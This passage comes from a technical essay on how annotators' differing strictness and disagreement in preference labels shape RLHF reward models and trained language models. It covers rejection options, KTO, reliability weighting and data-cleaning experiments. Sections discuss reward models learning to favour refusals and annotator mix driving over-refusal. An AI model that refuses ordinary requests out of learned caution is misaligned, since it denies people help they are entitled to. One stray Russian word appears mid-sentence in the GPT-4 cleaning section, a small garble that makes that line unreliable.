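Rho and Lee's threshold C(x) depends on the prompt but not on the annotator. They expect people to be less forgiving of errors in a factual answer than in a creative one, which seems reasonable, but the model has no term for one annotator being stricter than another. If the two annotators in the table label equal numbers of pairs, the model will learn a score of about −0.1 for A, which matches neither the first annotator's 1 nor the second's −1, and will classify A as slightly unacceptable.

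The zero point also depends on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose annotators see two copies of a response that half of them find acceptable. Half of the annotators would presumably reject both copies. But the model gives each copy its own independent error, so if both copies score 0, the predicted rejection rate is only a third. For the model to predict a rate of one half, the response would need a score of −0.69. Rho and Lee acknowledge that similar responses would need a more complicated model.

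Filtering the data also shifts the zero point of the reward scores. If a developer randomly discards half of the "neither" labels, the odds of choosing A over neither double, and every score rises by ln 2, or 0.69. Rho and Lee therefore advise against rebalancing the labels. The HelpSteer3 rule, which drops every pair that any annotator rejected, leaves no rejections to train on.

### How well the rejection option worked

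Rho and Lee tested their reward model on best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the developer uses the one the reward model scores highest. If all N are bad, the method still returns one. They call the result a false acceptance when the chosen response gets a positive score from the reward model but has a negative true score.

All the annotators in the experiment were simulated. A small language model continued the openings of IMDB film reviews, and continuations with positive sentiment counted as "good". An existing sentiment classifier gave each continuation a true score from −1 to 1. For each choice, the researchers added Gumbel errors to the true scores of two continuations and to an outside option fixed at zero, then recorded whichever came out highest. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

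As N rose from 1 to 32, false acceptances rose from 104 to 210, even though the average true score improved. More responses mean more chances that the reward model overrates a bad one. For example, if 95% of the responses to a hard prompt score below zero, the best of 16 will score above zero 56% of the time.

One way to reduce false acceptances is to raise the acceptance threshold as the number of responses grows. The system writes 16 responses and stops if the best one scores above 0.599. Otherwise it writes 16 more and requires a score of 0.748. If no response passes, it can decline to answer. This method cut false acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63, while the average true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

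The higher bar also rejects good responses. The share of accepted responses that were truly good rose from 88.0% to 94.3%. Together with the counts of false acceptances, these percentages imply that the number of good responses accepted fell from about 1,540 to about 1,040. (Both totals are larger than the 1,000 test prompts that Rho and Lee report, so some of the published figures must be wrong or count something else.)

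The experiment is also a weak test of the outside option. The 70% figure comes from comparing two ways of using what appears to be the same reward model, so the improvement is due to the stricter bar, not to training on rejections. The simulated annotators all had the same threshold, and their errors followed exactly the distribution that the model assumes. It is unknown how well the method would work with annotators who differ in strictness.

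### Harm flags and single marks

An annotator can also judge each response separately. Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train two models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, which Liu, Ge and Zhu describe as a way to decouple the two kinds of preference. For the cost model, annotators say which response is more harmful and also flag each one as harmful or harmless. The loss for a pair is

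−log σ(C_more − C_less) − log σ(s_more C_more) − log σ(s_less C_less)

where C_more and C_less are the costs of the more and less harmful responses, and s is 1 for a response flagged as harmful and −1 for one flagged as harmless. The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which fixes only the gap. The other two push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. Dai and colleagues then train the policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost under a limit.

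The zero point of the cost depends on how strict the annotators are when they flag responses as harmful. Based on the flags alone, if a share h of annotators flag a response, its cost is ln(h / (1 − h)). If 30% flag it, its cost is −0.85. If the developer hires a stricter panel and 70% flag it, its cost is 0.85, and the policy now has to avoid it or offset it elsewhere. The stricter panel might still have compared the responses exactly as the first panel did.

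KTO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without comparisons altogether. Each training example is a prompt, one response and a mark of "desirable" or "undesirable", much like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The name refers to Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. If r is the logarithm of how much more likely the policy is to write the response than the starting model, the loss is

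w_D [1 − σ(β(r − z))] for a desirable response

w_U [1 − σ(β(z − r))] for an undesirable one

Here z is the reference point, an estimate of how far the policy has moved on average. The parameter β controls how quickly the value of a change levels off, and the developer chooses the weights w_D and w_U. Training raises the probability of desirable responses and lowers that of undesirable ones.

Strictness therefore affects the direction of training. For the pair with qualities 5 and 4, an annotator with a threshold of 3 marks both responses desirable, which pushes the policy towards both. An annotator with a threshold of 6 marks both undesirable, which pushes the policy away from both, although the two annotators agree that A is better.

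KTO also resolves such conflicts more abruptly than the cost model does. If z stays fixed and the weights are equal, the loss keeps falling as the policy moves towards the majority's mark. KTO raises the probability of a response that 51% of annotators accept and lowers the probability of one that 49% accept, whereas Safe RLHF would give both a cost close to zero. If the developer doubles w_D, the acceptance rate above which KTO raises a response's probability falls from one half to one third. Developers may do this just because desirable marks are scarce, but it has the same effect as hiring more lenient annotators.

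None of this applies when a developer creates the marks from old comparisons by labeling each chosen response desirable and each rejected one undesirable. Rho and Lee object to this practice because a chosen response may still be unacceptable. Most of the chosen responses that auditors examined in Anthropic's harmlessness data were unacceptable.

### Parameters and weights for each annotator

Every method so far pools the annotators. If the dataset records who gave each label, a model can also estimate how each person labels. A simple version multiplies the gap between two responses by a factor k for each annotator:

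P(annotator picks A) = σ(k(r_A − r_B))

When A leads by one point, an annotator with k = 2 picks A 88% of the time, one with k = 0.3 picks it 57% of the time, and one with k = 0 guesses. Labels from consistent annotators therefore have more influence on the scores. The factor k measures consistency, not strictness, because strictness has already cancelled out of the gap between the two scores.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, ICML, 2026) describes each annotator in more detail. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), assumes that every pair has a hidden true label of A, B or a tie. For each annotator, it estimates a 3×3 confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each answer for each true label. Dawid and Skene introduced this approach in 1979.

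The tables and the true labels are both unknown, so RGPO estimates them in turn. It starts with a guess about the annotators and calculates how likely each label is to be the true one for every pair. It then uses those probabilities to update the annotators' tables, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. An annotator's reliability is the average of the three entries on the table's diagonal, which is the average chance of giving the right answer.

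RGPO then drops the pairs it classifies as ties and trains on the rest with DPO or a similar method. It weights each pair by how much the annotators who named a winner agreed, counting reliable annotators more. A unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, while an evenly split one still gets 0.5. If equally reliable annotators split three to two, the pair gets 0.51, more than half the weight of a unanimous pair.

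Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on the helpfulness labels in MultiPref, which come from 227 identified annotators, and in HelpSteer2. The table gives win rates in percent against older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks, with AlpacaEval 2 adjusted for length:

| Model and data | AlpacaEval 2: untrained | DPO | DPO with RGPO | Arena-Hard: untrained | DPO | DPO with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
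| Llama 3 8B, MultiPref | 30.3 | 35.6 | 38.3 | 36.9 | 43.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MultiPref | 49.1 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 74.4 | 78.2 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | 30.3 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 35.0 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HelpSteer2 | 49.1 | 44.3 | 46.4 | 74.4 | 74.8 | 76.9 |

("Untrained" means before preference training.) RGPO beat ordinary DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by one to three points. On HelpSteer2, ordinary DPO left the models worse than before in three of four cases, so much of RGPO's gain only made up for that harm. The largest gains came with SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use the starting model, where Qwen's AlpacaEval 2 score on MultiPref rose from 73.1 to 80.1.

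It isn't clear how much of this comes from knowing the annotators. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of labels as a separate annotator. RGPO also classified more pairs as ties than simple pooling did (29% instead of 12% on MultiPref) and discarded them. The researchers present a 19% drop in training time as a gain in efficiency, but the number of training pairs also fell by 19%.

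Removing labels that annotators had marked as uncertain helped less than RGPO, but it removed only 4% of the labels. A fairer test would use only the vote counts to drop as many disputed pairs as RGPO does.

### Whether a strict annotator looks unreliable

Huang and colleagues write in a summary for general readers that "different people may have different standards". They didn't test how RGPO treats a consistently strict annotator, but the answer is fairly clear from the definition of reliability, and it depends on the form and on what the annotator is strict about.

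Suppose a strict annotator uses MultiPref's single tie option whenever both responses fail. They answer "tie" for half of the pairs with a true winner, name the correct response in the other half, and recognise every true tie. Their diagonal entries are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, which average to a reliability of 0.67. A careless annotator who gets every kind of pair right two thirds of the time has the same score, even though they may often name the wrong winner and the strict annotator never does. The strict annotator's score also wouldn't stand out, since the average reliability in MultiPref was 0.65.

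The full table does distinguish them, and RGPO uses it to infer the true labels. Because the strict annotator never confuses A with B, a vote for A from this person is strong evidence that A is better. RGPO uses the single reliability score only later, to weight the pairs. The strict annotator's named winners then count for less than they should, though the narrow range of the weights limits this effect.

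If annotators score each response and the method uses only the difference between scores, strictness has no effect except at the bottom of the scale, where a strict annotator may give both responses a 1, which looks like a tie. In a forced choice, strict annotators look reliable unless they pick at random between bad responses instead of comparing them carefully. It is sensible to give the random picks less weight, but the same low weight then applies to those annotators' careful judgements of better responses.

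Strictness about harm in particular is more likely to be treated as error. In the earlier example, 60 annotators preferred the more helpful response and 40 ruled it out as too harmful. If the same people split this way over many such pairs, a model with one true label per pair will probably take the majority's choice as the true label and count the other 40 annotators as wrong each time, however consistent they are. Huang and colleagues say the hidden label isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer, but the reliability score still measures agreement with that label.

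Avoiding this would require separate parameters for strictness and consistency. With a rejection option, a developer could subtract a constant for each annotator from the scores, as psychometricians do when they estimate rater severity. In the earlier table, the log-odds of "neither" over A are about −1 for the first annotator and 1 for the second, and the difference recovers the 2 points by which the second is stricter. Neither Rho and Lee nor Huang and colleagues fit such a model. It would need annotator codes, a rejection option and shared prompts, and the developer would still have to choose which annotator's zero point the reward model should use.

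## What happens to the trained model

Training a language model tends to exaggerate whatever preference the reward scores contain, so the model can almost always favour a kind of response that only a modest majority of annotators preferred. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from differences in annotators' strictness, because most experiments on disputed labels don't separate those differences from mistakes.

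### How training amplifies a split

A number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a smaller β lets the policy drift further. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, write out how the reward relates to the policy that best balances reward and penalty:

r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π\*(y|x) is the probability that the best policy gives response y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, and Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Subtracting B's equation from A's removes Z(x), and rearranging gives

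π\*(A) / π\*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β).

If annotators split 70 to 30 in favour of A, the fitted gap is ln(70/30), or 0.85. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is (70/30)^10, or about 4,800. The table shows how often the best policy would write A rather than B, if the starting model wrote them equally often:

| Annotators who choose A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
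|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 0.02% |

At β = 1 the policy reproduces the annotators' split, and at smaller values it exaggerates it.

Suppose a user asks about something that others could misuse, where A is the fuller answer and B is the cautious one. Annotators who are strict about harm choose B, and the rest choose A. If 30% of annotators are strict, the trained model almost always gives the fuller answer. If the developer hires new people and the strict share rises to 55%, the gap becomes −0.20, and training cuts the odds of the fuller answer about sevenfold instead of raising them 4,800-fold. In a panel of 20, replacing two strict annotators with lenient ones could raise the share of fuller answers from 12% to 88%. The mix of annotators can therefore determine how cautious the model is, even if nobody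 intends it to. This matters for projects like Anthropic's early data collection, where roughly 20 people produced most of the labels.

Only strictness about a particular quality has this effect, because general strictness cancels out of the gap. Annotators who reject both responses and pick at random pull the split towards 50–50, which weakens the push towards A but can't turn it into a push towards B. If every annotator does this, the gap is zero and the policy keeps writing both responses as often as before.

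Amplification can also remove good answers. In the example from Chua and colleagues, both 1957 and 1963 are defensible dates for Malaysia's independence. If 70% of annotators picked 1957 in a forced choice, the best policy at β = 0.1 would almost never mention 1963, even if most annotators would have accepted it.

The direction of the effect is more believable than the figure of 4,800, because the calculation is idealised. It assumes that the reward model learns exactly the right gap, but a real one has to generalise from similar pairs, most of which have a single label. It also assumes that training reaches the best policy, but developers usually stop well before that. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained several policies with no drift penalty. Without that penalty, the best policy would write only the highest-scoring response, but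 these policies drifted gradually from the starting model over about 2,000 steps.

### Strict groups and the models they train

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come close to testing the annotator-mix example directly. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The replies came from a model without safety filters, so that participants would see some bad ones. The researchers then used DPO to train seven language models on ratings from different groups, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

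Some groups rated more harshly than others. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Liberals gave lower ratings for emotional awareness than conservatives did, and White participants gave lower ones than Black participants did. The trained models differed too:

| Quality | Stricter group | More lenient group | Stricter group's models compared with the other group's |
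|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Women | Men | 0.035 less toxic |
| Emotional awareness | Liberals | Conservatives | 0.049 more aware |
| Emotional awareness | White participants | Black participants | 0.046 more aware |

In all three comparisons, the stricter group's ratings produced models that did better on the quality being rated. The differences are fairly small compared with the 0.242 reduction in toxicity from training on everyone's toxicity ratings.

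There are possible explanations other than strictness. General strictness wouldn't change how a group ranks the replies, so the groups may have disagreed about particular replies. GPT-4o-mini may also judge emotional awareness more like the liberal and White participants do, which would make their models look better. People within each group disagreed a lot, so gender or politics is a poor predictor of how strict someone is.

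### Keeping, averaging or discarding conflicting ratings

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling conflicting toxicity ratings:

| Treatment | Change in the trained models' toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take a majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use only the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only replies on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

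The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting discards it. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data. Each reply had about three ratings, so keeping them all gives a model roughly three times as many labels to learn from as majority voting does. Raters disagreed on about 85% of replies, so the last method could have used only about 260 of the 1,761.

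Averaging is more informative. It leaves one rating per reply, just as using the first person's rating does, but it did almost as well as keeping every rating. If two people rate a reply 1 and a third rates it 5, the majority vote is 1, while the average is 2.3, which rounds to 2, so averaging preserves some of the third person's opinion. It also cancels some random error, and we can't tell from the experiment which of these effects helped.

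Finer rating scales also worked better. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. The researchers made the coarser scales by merging the original five-point ratings, and left out neutral ratings on the two-point scale. The result shows the effect of discarding detail, but not how people would answer a yes-or-no question, where each person would have to apply their own threshold.

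### Refusals and harmful answers

A model that refuses everything is rarely toxic, so low toxicity doesn't show whether a model has become too cautious. In Ali and colleagues' experiments, training on toxicity ratings alone also raised emotional awareness by 0.068, which blanket refusals probably wouldn't have done. But a direct measure of over-refusal would count how often a model refuses reasonable requests. The closest result so far is OpenAI's finding that human safety labels lowered a combined score for safety and usefulness, possibly because some annotators were strict.

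The Anthropic labels teach reward models to favour refusals. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a small reward model, one trained on other data and one trained on that data plus the Anthropic data. GPT-4 Turbo tagged each response for 19 features, and the researchers estimated how much each feature added to the score. Without the Anthropic data, a harmless response scored 0.85 points lower than an otherwise similar harmful one. With it, the harmless response scored 2.09 points higher, and the reward for refusing also rose. With β = 0.1, a gap of 2.09 would multiply the odds of the harmless response by more than a billion, which is another reason not to take the ideal calculation literally.

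Even so, this reward model scored the rejected response higher in 26% of the Anthropic pairs. In 8% of pairs, it matched the human label before training on the Anthropic data but not after. Many of the labels it contradicted may be questionable. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with 86% of the labels that the reward model matched both before and after training, but with only 34% of those it contradicted both times. Revel and colleagues studied only the reward model, so it is unclear whether a policy trained with it would refuse too much.

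Wang and colleagues did train policies, and their results suggest that bad labels in the Anthropic data make models more harmful. They trained ten reward models on the data and measured each pair's "preference strength", the average amount by which the ten models scored the chosen response above the rejected one. They then flipped the tenth of the labels with the lowest strength, trained a new reward model and used it to train a policy. GPT-4 compared that policy with one trained on the original labels:

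| Prompts | Flipped labels win | Tie | Original labels win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| Helpfulness | 20% | 60% | 20% |

Flipping a tenth of the labels made the model much less harmful without making it less helpful. This result is encouraging, but ordinary helpfulness prompts are a weak test for over-refusal, which is most likely on innocent requests that look dangerous.

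### Source-aware cleaning

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, the first version of the Wisconsin relabelling study, also tested a way to clean the Anthropic data automatically. Their method, source-aware cleaning, uses the votes of the eight-model committee:

- Where all eight models oppose the original label, it flips the label. This affects 7% of the dataset. Among relabelled pairs of this kind where the new annotators also opposed the label, the researchers blamed 64% on plain mistakes.
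- Where only one to three models support the label of a harmlessness pair, it removes the pair. This affects 31% of the harmlessness data, or about 8% of the whole dataset. The new annotators often called such pairs "both are bad".
- It keeps everything else, including most of the pairs where annotators differ in taste, criteria or thresholds.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B separately on the original and the cleaned data, using DPO with β = 0.1. On 100 prompts, GPT-4o judged that the model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time. Cleaning probably helped, but the figure is less impressive than it looks because two equally good models would each score above 50% if ties count as successes. With only 100 prompts, the margin of error is also about eight points either way.

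A ninth reward model scored the trained models' responses to the full test set:

| Treatment of the data | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 5.30 |
| Flip labels that all eight models oppose | 6.00 |
| Source-aware cleaning | 7.32 |
| Remove pairs whose label at least five models oppose | 7.14 |
| Flip the labels of those pairs | 7.40 |

Source-aware cleaning uses the method in the second row but also removes disputed harmlessness pairs. That extra step accounts for about two thirds of the gain, which fits the idea that forced choices between two bad responses damage training. But the simplest rule, which flips every label that at least five models contradict, did slightly better. Flipping shouldn't help when both responses are equally bad, because neither label is correct. The ninth reward model may share the committee's preferences and give higher scores to any method that imposes them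 on the data.

The model trained on cleaned data also predicted held-out labels with 83% accuracy, compared with 72% for the model trained on the original data. But each model had its own test set, and the cleaned one was easier because the committee had flipped some of its labels and removed many of its hard pairs. For example, a model that matched the committee's labels on 80% of the flipped pairs and the original workers' labels on 40% of the removed pairs could score 72% on the original test set and about 80% on the cleaned one.

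These results provide little evidence about the effect of threshold disputes. The method keeps most of them, so they are in both training sets, and comparing the two can't show that effect. Measuring it would require training one model with the threshold disputes and another without them. The committee's votes can't be used to identify these disputes, and having people label and explain 160,000 pairs would be expensive.

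### Cleaning with GPT-4

Liu and colleagues cleaned the Anthropic data with GPT-4 instead of a committee. They asked it four times which response in each pair was better and compared its answers with the original label:

| GPT-4's verdict | Training set | Harmlessness test set |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner at least three times out of four | 68% | 35% |
| Opposite winner at least three times | 27% | 21% |
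| Toxic | 1% | 39% |
| Vague (two votes each) | 3% | 5% |

The 39% is close to the 43.7% of chosen responses that human auditors rated harmful in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. But it is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's other counts, because GPT-4 marked fewer than 1% of pairs as toxic in a test set that is supposed to mix harmlessness and helpfulness data.

The researchers dropped the toxic and vague pairs, along with a few that were empty or contained the same response twice. They then used DPO to train two models, each once on the original data and once on the cleaned data. On harmlessness prompts, cleaning raised the average reward by 0.8 points for both models (from −9.7 to −8.9 for one of them). On helpfulness prompts, the gains were 0.3 and 0.4 points. As in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, better labels helped more with harmlessness than with helpfulness.

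This experiment doesn't isolate strictness either. It классифицирует pairs as "vague" when GPT-4 contradicted itself, but annotators with different thresholds can disagree even when each is consistent. The instructions also told GPT-4 to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas human annotators differ in how they weigh the two.

### Cleaning other datasets

Yeh and Li tested 13 cleaning methods on four datasets in their 2025 benchmark. Several used votes from the new six-model committee. The table shows the average reward after DPO training:

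| Treatment of the data | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs whose label most models oppose | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip the labels of those pairs | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove pairs whose label all models oppose | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Flip the labels of those pairs | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |

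Removing pairs by majority vote gave the best reward of all 13 methods on every dataset. Flipping the same labels helped only on the Anthropic data, so the good result for flipping in the 2024 study doesn't seem to generalise. Yeh and Li explain that flipping fixes a pair only if the annotator named the wrong winner. They read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had voted against and found that many had poor prompts for which neither label is right, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products.

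Removal by majority vote also worked better on some datasets than others. It raised the reward for all five base models on the Anthropic data and on PKU-SafeRLHF, both of which include safety judgements. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, it raised the reward in only five of the ten combinations of model and dataset.

The numbers are noisy, however. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models opposed halved the reward, while removing a larger set that includes those pairs raised it by a third. Differences in label quality alone are unlikely to produce both results. The reward for uncleaned Anthropic data also differs between studies. It is 6.00 here and 5.30 in the 2024 study, although both trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and used the same reward model as judge. That difference is as large as the apparent benefit of flipping the unanimously opposed labels in the 2024 study.

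One of the other methods comes closer to testing the effect of removing close pairs, where general strictness matters most. Yeh and Li trained reward models on each dataset, then removed the 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of pairs in which the chosen response had the smallest lead or was behind. Training on the cleaned data produced a higher reward than training on the uncleaned data in only six of the 16 cases, and on UltraFeedback the reward fell with every further cut. Discarding close pairs therefore does not reliably raise the reward, although this method also removes mistakes.

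Yeh and Li acknowledge that preference data has no ground truth, so they can measure whether cleaning improves a model's scores but not whether it removed the right labels.

### When disagreement does harm

Labels that favor the worse response do the most damage. Wang and colleagues divided the Anthropic training data into ten equal groups by preference strength and trained a separate reward model on each. The models trained on the two weakest groups did worse than chance at predicting held-out labels, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. The models trained on the other six groups all learned something useful. This pattern is partly a result of the method, because the weakest groups consist of labels that contradict the general pattern in the data. But GPT-4's agreement with held-out labels also rose with preference strength, from 16% for the 500 weakest labels to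 54% for those with a strength near zero and 96% for the 500 strongest.

Conflicts caused by general strictness probably fall mostly among pairs with a reward gap near zero. At worst, annotators who reject both responses choose at random, which weakens the measured preference but doesn't systematically reverse it. If 95% of careful annotators prefer response A, but a fifth of the whole panel rejects both responses and chooses at random, A's share of wins falls to 86%. The reward gap, in log-odds, shrinks from 2.9 to 1.8, but A still ranks first.

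Random winners do more harm when the reward model memorises individual pairs. Label smoothing limits the harm by counting each recorded winner as only part of a win, much as the half-win rule does for ties. If the winner gets 0.7 of a win and the loser 0.3, the best gap between their scores is 0.85, so training doesn't keep pushing the scores apart indefinitely. Wang and colleagues found that smoothing helped even on the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences, where an ordinary reward model quickly learned superficial patterns.

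Keeping only the pairs that everyone agrees on is not a good solution. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this on a simulated walking figure, whose performance a programmed reward can measure exactly. Fifty people compared each pair of short videos, and the majority vote became the label. The researchers then trained reward models on 100 pairs with the highest agreement, 100 random pairs or 100 with the lowest agreement. In the results, 1 means that the figure did as well as one trained on the programmed reward:

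| Training pairs | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Most agreed on | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Least agreed on | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training on random pairs worked better than training on high-agreement pairs on two tasks, and the difference on the third was small. Pairs that everyone agrees on are often obvious, so they may teach little about finer distinctions. The disputed pairs were the least useful, but the figure still learned from them. The experiment used a single round of feedback. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the highest- and lowest-agreement sets shared 27 pairs.

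The same experiment suggests that allowing ties can help when both options are poor. Early in training, the figure mostly flailed about, and people often called a pair equal, while a program that labelled pairs by the true reward always picked a winner. At this stage, the human labels led to better performance on all three tasks (for example, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking), and Metcalf and colleagues think the ties may explain this. By the end of training, when the figure had improved and the differences were subtler, the program's labels worked better.

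Strictness about harm is harder to deal with, because strict annotators consistently prefer the answer that the majority rejects. In the earlier example, 30% of annotators always prefer the cautious answer. A committee of reward models that has learned the majority's preferences will tend to score the answers in the opposite order, and reliability weighting will tend to treat these annotators as unreliable. If the developer then flips or removes their labels, a 70–30 split becomes unanimous, and training pushes the policy even further towards the fuller answer. The average reward may well rise, since the reward model used for evaluation was probably trained on data with similar majorities. A developer who looks only at that score could mistake the model's reduced caution for an improvement due to cleaner data.
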